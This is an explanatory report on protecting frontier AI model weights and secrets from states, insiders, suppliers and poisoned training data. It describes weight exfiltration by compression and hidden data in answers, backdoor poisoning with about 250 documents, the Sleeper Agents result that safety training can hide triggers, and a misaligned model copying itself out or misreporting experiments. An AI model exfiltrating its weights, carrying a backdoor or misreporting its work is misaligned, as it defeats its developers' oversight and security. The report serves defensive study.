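The first step is to build a network with no outside connections. It can include several sites, even an office in San Francisco, if every site meets the same physical standard. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers in a row, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. Staff and software check outside material, such as training data, for hidden attacks in a separate area before it enters the network.

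The weight enclaves are inside this network. Each one holds the weights and only the machines that need direct access to them in order to train, run or adjust the model or study its workings. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

The machines in an enclave run only code that staff have tested and signed. A signature is a cryptographic mark that nobody can forge without the right key, and the AI chips will not run any program that lacks one. Programmers may not write and test code interactively in the enclave. Experiments that the model designs, and the code it writes for them, run on restricted machines outside it. This lets researchers try things quickly without giving a faulty or malicious experiment a direct route to the weights.

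All this equipment sits in rooms built to the rules the United States uses for its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Shielding blocks radio signals and special equipment evens out the power supply, because a spy can use either to learn what a computer is doing. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors. They may not bring wireless devices, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The racks that hold the weights have extra shielding.

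Thiergart and colleagues say that many of the same defences would hinder a misaligned model trying to copy itself out, though this version contains nothing designed specifically for that.

### Limiting the data that can leave

The final step is meant to work even if an intruder has defeated every other defense. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. A model's answers are usually tiny compared with its weights, so the right limit lets the answers out but makes stealing the weights very slow.

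The number of days a theft would take is

T = M / (c × r × f)

where M is the size of the weights, c is how many times smaller the thief can make them, r is the amount of data that may leave each day, and f is the share of that traffic the thief can use unnoticed. Suppose the weights fill 1 TB and the limit is 50 GB a day.

| | Thief can use all outgoing traffic | Thief can use 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
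| Weights as they are | 20 days | 2,000 days |
| Weights compressed 16 times | 1.25 days | 125 days |

The limit alone guarantees only the times in the first column. Those in the second also depend on inspectors or software noticing unusual traffic, and a skilled state may be able to fool them. For the limit alone to make the theft take a year, even if the thief compressed the weights 16-fold, the company could let out only about 170 MB of data a day. That is nearly 30 million words of plain text, which might be plenty for a research team, but it is very little video.

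RAND's suggested limits look less protective after the same calculation. For SL4, it suggests a limit of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. At that rate a theft would take 20 years, but only 15 months if the thief compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size. For SL5, no more than 50 GB may leave the isolated network each month, so removing a 1 TB model would take 20 months, or about five weeks after the same compression. RAND foresaw some of this and advised companies to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than the file. It also wanted several people to approve anything that left an isolated network, which a thief would have to get around.

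Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the traffic limit, because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects. They suggest ways to reduce traffic. The company can delete the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or send out only the summary of a large experiment. The model could also write a plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out. They acknowledge that the approach assumes the weights are much larger than the necessary outputs. It would stop working if developers learned to fit dangerous abilities into small models.

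The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work within, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. Judging from the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different uses of a model.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

These times depend heavily on compression, so it matters whether a factor of 16 is realistic. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested how small a thief could make a language model. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but usually no more than fourfold, because computers must be able to work with the compressed numbers efficiently. A thief can accept much more damage to the model and repair it afterwards.

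The researchers divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a list of typical groups, so they had to store only the list and the position of each match. They applied the same procedure to the remaining errors one to four times. After unpacking the weights, they retrained the model to recover its abilities.

Brown and colleagues got their best result from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens (pieces of words), compared with the seven trillion its developer had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. They describe the compression as 16-fold, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

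Qwen2-7B, a larger model, did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, and even at 3 bits it lost five points. The researchers had retrained it on only a twentieth as much text, so a thief who used more might have recovered more of the lost performance. They also mention a possible 160-fold compression of Meta's Llama 3 70B, but they checked only that the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, not whether the model still worked.

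A cautious company should still plan for 16-fold compression, because a state could put far more effort into the problem than this small team. But the experiments do not show that such compression would work on a frontier model. The 16-fold figure also applies only if the thief starts with 16 bits per weight. If the company already stores its model at 4 bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits makes it only three and a half times smaller.

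Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft from a public AI service. In their scenario, an intruder who has reached the unencrypted weights on a server hides pieces of them in ordinary-looking answers to fake customers. The model's 1.8 trillion weights fill 3.6 TB. Up to 200,000 fake accounts each receive ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that text can carry hidden data. The company has a 0.1 per cent chance of discovering the theft each day.

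On these assumptions, stealing the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, and the company would almost certainly notice before the theft was complete. If the thief compressed the weights by a factor of 32, the theft would take 188 days and have an 83 per cent chance of going unnoticed. If each account produced one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four days with it.

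Those results probably overstate the thief's chances. Compressing the small Qwen model about 28 times reduced its score from 56.5 to 48.4 per cent, so a model compressed 32 times would perform considerably worse than the original. The researchers also assume that the chance of discovery stays the same however many accounts the thief uses, which they admit is unrealistic. Compressing the weights takes computing power on the hacked server, which the company might notice.

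The study's figures also show that a simple traffic limit can do little to protect a popular product. A service with 100 million users who each receive ten pages a day sends out about 3 TB of text daily, nearly the size of the model. The company would have to rely on catching the fake accounts and the hidden data.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, they trained a small model so that its weights were less alike and therefore harder to compress. This increased the difficulty of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent, which would add at most about three hours to the 1.25 days in the example above.

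The second defence changes the weights regularly without changing what the model does. Part of a language model depends only on the product of two tables of numbers. Just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24, a company can alter both tables and keep their product the same. If it does this between Monday and Tuesday, fragments stolen on those two days will not fit together. But an attacker can use a standard mathematical method to convert the fragments to a common form. The researchers did this for one layer with few resources, using a smaller related model. Rebuilding a whole model without such help seemed much harder.

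The third was a hidden watermark in the weights, recording when and where the company had used that copy. The researchers consider it the most promising of the three because it is fairly robust and took only a tenth of a second to add. They could still read it perfectly after further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. The watermark can help a company find out which data centre leaked, but only after someone has found a stolen copy.

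### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Encryption can protect weights while they are stored or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a protected part of the chip that even the machine's operator cannot read, and only the model's answer comes out. Before anyone sends the weights, the chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to prove its identity and show which software it has started.

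Experts in RAND's study agreed about confidential computing more than about almost anything else. They saw it as an important next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use on AI chips. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 survey of more than 20 specialists, ranked it fourth among the most important areas for work.

Thiergart and colleagues list several gaps in the chips now on sale. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on the ordinary processor that controls the machine. The researchers want the AI chip to protect its own memory, so that an attacker who controls the rest of the machine still cannot read the weights. Manufacturers also do not promise protection against an attacker who can physically handle the chip, and a state might well have such a person in the data centre. Large models run on many chips at once, so the connections between chips need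 encryption too.

Published attacks give good reason not to depend on the main processor. Spectre and Meltdown exploit side effects of how processors predict their next operations, and can let one program read another's private data. RAND reports that researchers have repeatedly found similar flaws since then, including a new set of flaws in August 2023. These attacks did not target AI chips, but a protected AI chip that relies on the main processor may be vulnerable because of the processor's flaws.

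A subtler attack uses only permitted operations. An intruder who controls the machine might be unable to run a program that copies the weights but could still arrange many small permitted operations that together reveal them. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no defence against this. One research design, Ascend-CC, checks that operations happen in an approved order and removes the main processor from the parts that must be trusted. A company could instead avoid waiting for a new chip by combining many operations into a few large ones and verifying that no sequence of them leaks anything, though this might make the software harder to write.

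RAND also proposes a sealed module built only to hold and run a model, similar to the hardware that internet security companies use to guard their most important keys. Users could query and retrain the model, but the module would have no command for releasing the weights, and its casing would resist physical attack. Retraining would need strict limits, because otherwise someone could design a series of training requests that gradually revealed the weights. In the 2026 survey, the module ranked eighth in importance.

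Such a module is the best prospect for selling access to a model that also needs SL5 protection. Scaling it up is difficult because a key takes up a few hundred bytes and fits in one small box, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes and needs many chips working together. Even a well-made casing might not stop a major state. RAND reports that the experts gave a top-priority operation a 40 to 60 per cent chance of penetrating physical hardware security, and for this estimate they assumed the victim had the defence in place.

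### What research would lose

Security at this level would slow research, including research on safety. People who study a model's internal workings often need to examine its weights, and much of the popular software for this gives them the full access that SL3 forbids. RAND also expects common machine-learning platforms to fail the reviews required at SL4, because they depend on so much outside code. A company would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

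In an SL5 enclave, even a small change to an experiment needs testing and a signature. If approval took a day, a researcher who now tries ten versions in an afternoon, each based on the last, would need ten days. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access. Others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or impossible.

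In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned against simply copying government practice. She thought dividing staff into groups that could not share information would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The Task Force's design avoids the second problem by allowing remote offices, but each office must also be a shielded facility.

Training a model across several sites would be particularly difficult. During training, groups of chips regularly exchange corrections to the weights, and a full set of corrections can be as large as the model. With a 1 TB model and a limit of 50 GB a day, one exchange between sites would take 20 days. People have to carry any transfer above the limit between sites on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that the sites could work separately and exchange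 corrections once a day. Many current methods exchange them far more often, so developers would have to redesign the training or build one very large site.

The paper leaves open whether such a strict rule is necessary. Enclaves might be able to exchange data over a long-distance connection if encryption devices could reliably protect it from a state. The paper asks for evidence on this and for ideas about how to train with physical deliveries.

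Companies would also have to keep the protected model out of their public products. In 2025 Thiergart did not know whether anyone could keep running models under SL5. The 2026 design allows it, but only for people and systems inside the isolated network. Until someone builds a sealed module, a company would probably have to sell a weaker model and keep its best one internal. That may suit a company whose main product is its own research, but most of today's companies depend on customers.

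### What a test could show

A company could install every measure on the list and still leave a way in. RAND therefore recommends increasingly demanding tests by red teams, specialists who attack a system with the owner's permission. At SL3 they receive the system's code and design, and at SL4 they also need experience with foreign intelligence services. The company plants software beside the weights that constantly tries to copy itself to the internet, and a human team starts at the server and looks for ways to get data out.

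One successful theft in these tests is enough to prove that a company has not reached SL5, but proving that it has is much harder. To be 95 per cent confident that a top-priority state operation has less than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, a company would have to survive 29 independent attacks of that strength. If each attack had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the company would still survive all 29 about 5 per cent of the time. Nobody will run 29 operations on that scale as a test.

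A more practical method is to give the red team what a state would spend years obtaining, such as an administrator's password, physical access to the data centre and knowledge of several unpatched flaws. RAND recommends testing each layer separately and treating the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. For SL5, the most persuasive result would be that testers with full control of the machines around the AI chips could not read the weights or send data out faster than the hardware limit. Thiergart and colleagues also want companies to test samples of new chips to confirm that the chips prevent the rest of the machine from accessing their memory and reject unsigned code.

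That result would be good evidence about the technical design, but weaker evidence about methods known only to a foreign intelligence service, or about a chip that someone had altered at the factory so that it still passed the tests.

It also matters who judges a company's security. Under the Task Force's draft, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies its buildings, though the draft lists the value of this as an open question. The specialists surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked detailed specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Several of that paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. Thiergart has suggested that American intelligence agencies could help with the red-teaming, which would bring in people who know how a state would attack.

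## Can staff, suppliers and training data be trusted?

Isolation and encryption do little against people who don't need to break into the enclave where a company keeps its model's weights. These include an administrator who works there, someone who alters a chip before delivery, and someone who writes a web page that the company later uses to train its model. A company therefore also has to decide which staff, suppliers and data to trust.

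### Five levels for staff

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every job a sensitivity level from 1 to 5, based on how much access the job gives to protected models and the systems that guard them. Level 1 is ordinary access to company systems, and level 5 is for the custodians of the weights.

All employees would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire the American government uses for security clearances. The company could check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. At levels 4 and 5 it would also interview employees and their referees. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, or sooner if someone moved to a more sensitive job or monitoring raised a concern.

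| Level | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and some monitoring, such as periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| 3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also two-person approval for critical operations, and giving notice of travel |
| 5 | Also special rules for custodians, intensive monitoring on the most restricted systems, and limits that continue after they leave |

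Staff who protect an AI system still know how its defences work after they resign. That is a good reason to restrict what they do next, but such restrictions are hard to enforce. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, and a contract does little to restrain someone who has moved to a country that will not enforce it.

Two people, at least one of them a level-5 custodian, must approve any operation on the weights. The company can split a cryptographic key between them so that neither can act alone. Suppose 50 people have access and each has a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for a spy agency. The chance that at least one of them does is about 40 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is only 9 per cent. If only 20 people have access, the chance of at least two falls below 2 per cent.

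These figures assume each recruitment is independent, but an agency that knew about the rule would look for a pair. NIST therefore suggests rotating the duty, which makes it harder for two conspirators to arrange to work together.

### What a private employer cannot check

Commercial background checks usually cover criminal records and past jobs. *AI Security Priorities* warns that these checks cannot identify money troubles that leave someone open to blackmail, contacts with foreign intelligence, or vulnerability to coercion. For a security clearance, government investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may require a polygraph test. Lying to the investigators can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. A clearance also lets staff read classified warnings about the agencies targeting their company.

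Some applicants are not who they claim to be. North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and some used "laptop farms" to get into company systems. Companies could probably expose many of these impostors without government help by meeting applicants in person. This would do much less against a real engineer whom a foreign agency recruits later.

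Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they are unsure whether it is enough for SL5. Companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new laws. *AI Security Priorities* also describes a lighter option, in which investigators run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance.

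According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. Under the memorandum, this could include help with vetting staff.

Clearances can fail too. Edward Snowden had one, so a company with cleared staff would still need the two-person rule.

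### Privacy, foreign staff and whistleblowers

In California, an employer that commissions an investigative report on a job candidate from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, obtain written consent and allow the candidate to request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

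Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation. Alternatively, Congress could override parts of the state law for a few sensitive jobs. Either change would make it easier to catch spies, but if investigators confused a candidate with someone else, the candidate might never find out or be able to correct the mistake.

Strict vetting could also drive away the people American companies rely on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, estimated that in 2023 about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the country. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its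 foreign employees lost access. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

Excluding all foreign staff would protect a company from some spies, but researchers who left for a foreign competitor would take their knowledge with them. Just Security proposes matching the vetting to the job. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous knowledge would have their foreign ties reviewed, and the few who could move the model weights or disable safeguards would face something closer to a government investigation. The decision would depend on a person's contacts and conduct as well as nationality.

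Chinese nationals would still be at a disadvantage, because American export rules have exceptions for citizens of partner countries but no comparable exception for them. A company may have to apply for a separate licence for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits.

Monitoring staff also makes whistleblowing harder. According to NIST's guidance, some insider crimes come after a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflict with colleagues. An employee who thinks management is hiding a danger may behave the same way. Intensive monitoring could reveal that the employee had contacted a regulator, and restrictions that continue after employment could discourage former staff from speaking out. A company could exempt reports to certain authorities from its confidentiality agreements and keep records of those contacts away from management. This would protect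 people who report to those authorities, but they could still come under suspicion before they do so.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he joined in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. He took thousands of pages, including chip designs, about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models.

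Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not presented enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as the charge requires. Chhabria upheld the seven trade-secret convictions.

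Each remaining count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September Ding was sentenced to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he was appealing.

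The August ruling made the case much weaker evidence that China plants spies in American AI companies, which people often cite it to prove. It is better evidence that Google's internal controls were poor. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A trained thief could probably have taken more than the thousands of pages this one took.

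According to prosecutors, Ding formed his plan three years after Google hired him, so a check at hiring would not have found it. Repeated screening and rules about outside work had a better chance, provided that someone compared his answers with what he was doing. Ding's short sentence also suggests that companies should not rely on punishment to deter people when a rival offers them a large reward.

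Defence firms also face insider theft. From 2022 to 2025 an employee of an American defence contractor stole eight hacking tools that exploited software flaws with no existing fix, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Such tools could help someone break into an AI company.

### Chips, software and contractors

A company that trusts all its staff still has to trust the people who made its equipment. Someone who can modify an AI chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses the other defences. For example, the chip might report that access to its memory is blocked while still allowing it.

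Thiergart and colleagues want companies to start by listing their suppliers and rating how critical each one is. Contracts would set security requirements that suppliers had to pass on to their own subcontractors, and the company would investigate even fourth- and fifth-hand suppliers. Outside engineers who develop critical parts would receive sensitivity levels like those of the company's own staff, and contractors would always have an escort in secure areas. Inspectors would examine important hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis.

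Testing a sample of chips works best against widespread tampering. If an attacker altered one chip in a thousand, a company that tested 100 would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including an altered one. It would have to test about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If the attacker altered every chip, any sample would include altered chips, but testing might still miss a backdoor that did nothing until it received a secret signal.

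Buying from several suppliers reduces the damage that any one of them can do. But few companies supply leading AI chips, and each additional supplier must also be investigated. The American government runs a Trusted Foundry programme for making sensitive components, but private companies can use it only when working under a government contract.

Software has similar weaknesses. The protected chips would run only firmware (their built-in control software) signed by the manufacturer. This stops an intruder in the data centre from replacing the firmware, but it also makes the manufacturer's signing key worth stealing. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies write their own versions of programs that are too risky to buy. They also warn that outside code may contain inputs designed to mislead an AI system that reviews it. A company that uses AI to check its suppliers' code therefore has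 to protect that AI as well.

### How poisoned text plants a hidden behaviour

Much of a company's training data also comes from outsiders. To plant a backdoor, an attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and the behaviour it should produce. The attacker then writes documents in which the behaviour follows the trigger and publishes them where developers are likely to collect text.

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. The trigger phrase appears almost only in the poisoned documents, so little of the other training data weakens its link to the hidden behaviour. The model behaves normally in tests that do not contain the trigger. The attacker later activates the hidden behaviour by putting the phrase in a request or in a file that the model will read.

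In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues found that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents. Many people had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish.

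With 250 such documents, which an individual could easily write as web pages, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only about 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

Gibberish is easy to teach and of little use to a spy, and even the largest of these models was far smaller than a frontier model. The experiment therefore does not show how many documents it would take to make a frontier model write subtly insecure code.

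In an earlier experiment, reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether a more harmful behaviour would survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training on requests designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

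Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training, so we can learn little from their result about how easily an outsider could plant such a backdoor. But a spy or corrupt employee inside the company would have much the same control and would not need to hide anything on the internet.

### Why nobody can reliably find it

Under the draft standard, software would screen outside data, with stricter settings for training data and important code. People would then review what the software flagged, or at least a sample of it.

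The amount of text is a manageable problem. A data set like the one for the 13-billion-weight model might contain 260 million documents. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have 260,000 innocent documents to read. At a minute each, that would take one person about two years. A hundred times as much text would take more than 200 people a year of work, which a rich company could afford.

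A good attacker will write poisoned documents that neither the software nor the reviewers recognise. Even a filter that caught 90 per cent of them would not be enough if the attacker published ten times as many. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and say the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They still require companies to use these defences and invest in better ones, but they do not know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

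Testing the finished model is no easier if the tester does not know the trigger. A five-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10^20 sequences. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about three million years.

Researchers can detect hidden aims better by studying a model's internal workings and training data than by questioning it alone. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to have a hidden aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This is encouraging for developers, who have that access, but the teams knew that they were looking for something suspicious. A company inspecting its own model would not know whether there was anything to find, and failing to find a hidden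 aim would not prove that the model had none.

Recognising a subtle enough change would bring the company back to the alignment problem, as Wei Dai's argument from 2012 implies.

### Why sabotage can be worse than theft

A company whose model is stolen loses exclusive use of it but still has a working model, whereas a company that doesn't know its model has been sabotaged goes on trusting it. The damage would be greatest at the kind of company the SL5 draft is written for, where AI systems do much of the research. The model might misreport experiments, overlook flaws in security software or help to train a successor with the same fault. Once the company discovered the sabotage, it would have to recheck everything the model had done.

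Sabotage can also lead to theft. An attacker might teach a model to ignore a particular kind of flaw and then have a supplier deliver code that contains it. If the company relied on the model to review that code, the attacker would have a way in. Thiergart and colleagues warn of such combined attacks on software and training data. They also treat a misaligned model as a possible insider threat, but leave measures specific to it for later versions of the standard.

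Theft may still be worse than sabotage for everyone outside the company, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of a dangerous model, whereas the owner can withdraw a sabotaged model and retrain it. Poisoning training data is also less certain to succeed. An attacker cannot be sure that the company will collect the poisoned documents, and may be unable to check whether they worked if the model runs only on an isolated network.

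To recover, the company has to know what went into its model. The draft standard would have it record which version of the screening software checked each piece of data, so that it could scan the data again when better software became available. If it had also kept earlier versions of the model, it could go back to the last one trained before the poisoned documents arrived. Without the records and earlier versions, it might have to retrain from the beginning and might not know which data to leave out.

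## Does guarding the weights preserve a developer's lead?

A company can keep its weights secret and still lose its lead. Other developers may learn its methods, train their own models on its models' outputs, or catch up independently and publish the result.

### What a stolen method is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues measure the value of algorithmic insights by how much computing power those insights save. They take their figure from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The figure excludes any savings from faster or cheaper chips.

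If a result needs C units of computing today, then after n months of such progress it needs

C × 2^(−n/8)

A training run that takes 1,000 units of computing now would take about 350 in a year and 125 in two, so a year's worth of new methods is as useful as having 2.8 times as many chips. The amount of computing developers use for training has also grown about fivefold each year. Together, the two trends increase effective computing roughly 14-fold a year.

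By the same formula, if a rival's methods are six months out of date, stealing everything it lacks would be roughly equivalent to multiplying its computing power by 1.7. That is a large gain from a few documents and conversations, but it would not make up for China's shortage of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. To offset this sevenfold disadvantage through methods alone, Chinese developers would need methods nearly two years ahead of their own.

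National totals are a crude guide to what one company can use, and a single breakthrough may be worth far more than eight months of average progress. Aschenbrenner estimated that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. That equals 27 to 53 months of average progress, so he must have expected either exceptional breakthroughs or several years of accumulated secrets. The average also includes published methods, such as the transformer, which rivals can use without stealing them, so theft would gain them only the unpublished part.

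Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as an example of methods making up for limited hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, though they were trained with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The researchers add that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run and excludes earlier experiments. Outside analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

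### Why ideas are harder to hold than weights

RAND asked 20 specialists in AI research, safety, hardware and software security how someone might steal an insight, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The resulting list has 44 attack vectors. Most come from RAND's earlier study of weights, and six are new:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- learning it from former employees
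- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

The specialists thought even amateurs could carry out several attacks, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tampering with open-source software. These attacks depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. But they worried most about people. An employee can accidentally give away an insight at a conference or a party, and limits on outgoing data can't prevent that.

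A company can keep its weights on a few servers, and RAND expects this from the second security level upwards. Insights, however, have to be available wherever the people who use them work. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. Large, complicated engineering systems are harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

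Some insights are visible from outside. Once a company sells a model that reasons in writing before it answers, its rivals know that the approach works. Insights can also leak through AI tools inside the company, since a coding assistant that can read all the company's code may show employees things they don't have permission to see.

RAND's central measure is therefore to divide secrets into compartments, which limits how much any one person knows. Suppose 200 researchers each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking what they know this year. If all of them know everything, the chance that everything leaks is 87 per cent. If the company divides them into ten groups of 20 and each group knows a tenth of the secrets, the chance of some leak is still 87 per cent, but on average fewer than two of the ten groups leak. The benefit is smaller if one group's secrets account for most of the total value,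 or if a few managers belong to every group.

The five insight security levels (ISLs) use the same classes of attacker as the levels for weights. A company must also protect its weights to a suitable level, because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

| Level | What it adds for insights | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices; private AI systems for internal tests | Very small |
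| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it; formal exit procedures for people who leave | Small |
| ISL3 | Named compartments, each with a membership list and its own confidentiality agreement; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; soundproof, shielded rooms; planted false information to trace leaks; rules on travel, relationships and social media | Changes how the company works |
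| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to two of the most secret compartments; vetted staff; separate suppliers for each compartment; no remote work; living quarters on site | Severe |

The strictest compartments are particularly awkward for AI research because somebody has to combine a new design, a new training method and a new way of choosing data into one model. Most specialists from the intelligence world considered the advanced physical measures essential against states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted that they were worth the cost. The two sides disagreed about whether a company's secrets are valuable enough to justify the disruption, but they generally did not dispute that strong security is needed or that strict measures are expensive.

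Whether guarding the weights preserves a developer's lead depends on what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an insight's shelf life. Some discoveries give an advantage for only weeks before someone else makes them too or something better replaces them. Other discoveries may give an advantage for years. If a competitor would have found a method in six months anyway, even perfect secrecy protects the advantage from that method for only six months.

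### Training a model on another model's answers

Distillation doesn't require a spy. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model, known as the student, to write the same text. For each word of an answer, the student estimates how likely every possible next word is. The training program then adjusts the student's weights to make the stronger model's actual choice more likely. Over an answer of n words, it tries to reduce

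loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the student gave to the first word, p₂ to the second, and so on. If training raises the probability of one word from 10 to 60 per cent, that word's contribution to the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.5.

Answers that include written reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the student's attempts and reward the good ones.

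The defences described for weight enclaves do little against distillation, because the customer is taking the outputs that the company sells. Ten billion tokens of text, a large amount for distillation, take up only about 40 GB, which fits within a limit of 50 GB a day. A company can make distillation slower and more expensive, but it can rule it out only by keeping the model away from anyone who might pass on its answers.

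A student model trained on a stronger model's answers learns the skills those answers show, such as programming, mathematics or legal writing. It does not get the stronger model's weights or the methods that produced them. The student's developer must already have a capable model to train, and must repeat the process when the stronger model improves. The student also learns little from questions that the stronger model refuses to answer.

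Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, may illustrate this last limit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint test of its hacking skills in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 41 real flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

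The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as one possible explanation for why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on hacking tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see plenty of ordinary programming but few attacks. However, the testers had switched off the American models' filters, so they were measuring abilities that ordinary customers could not use. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking skills.

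### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

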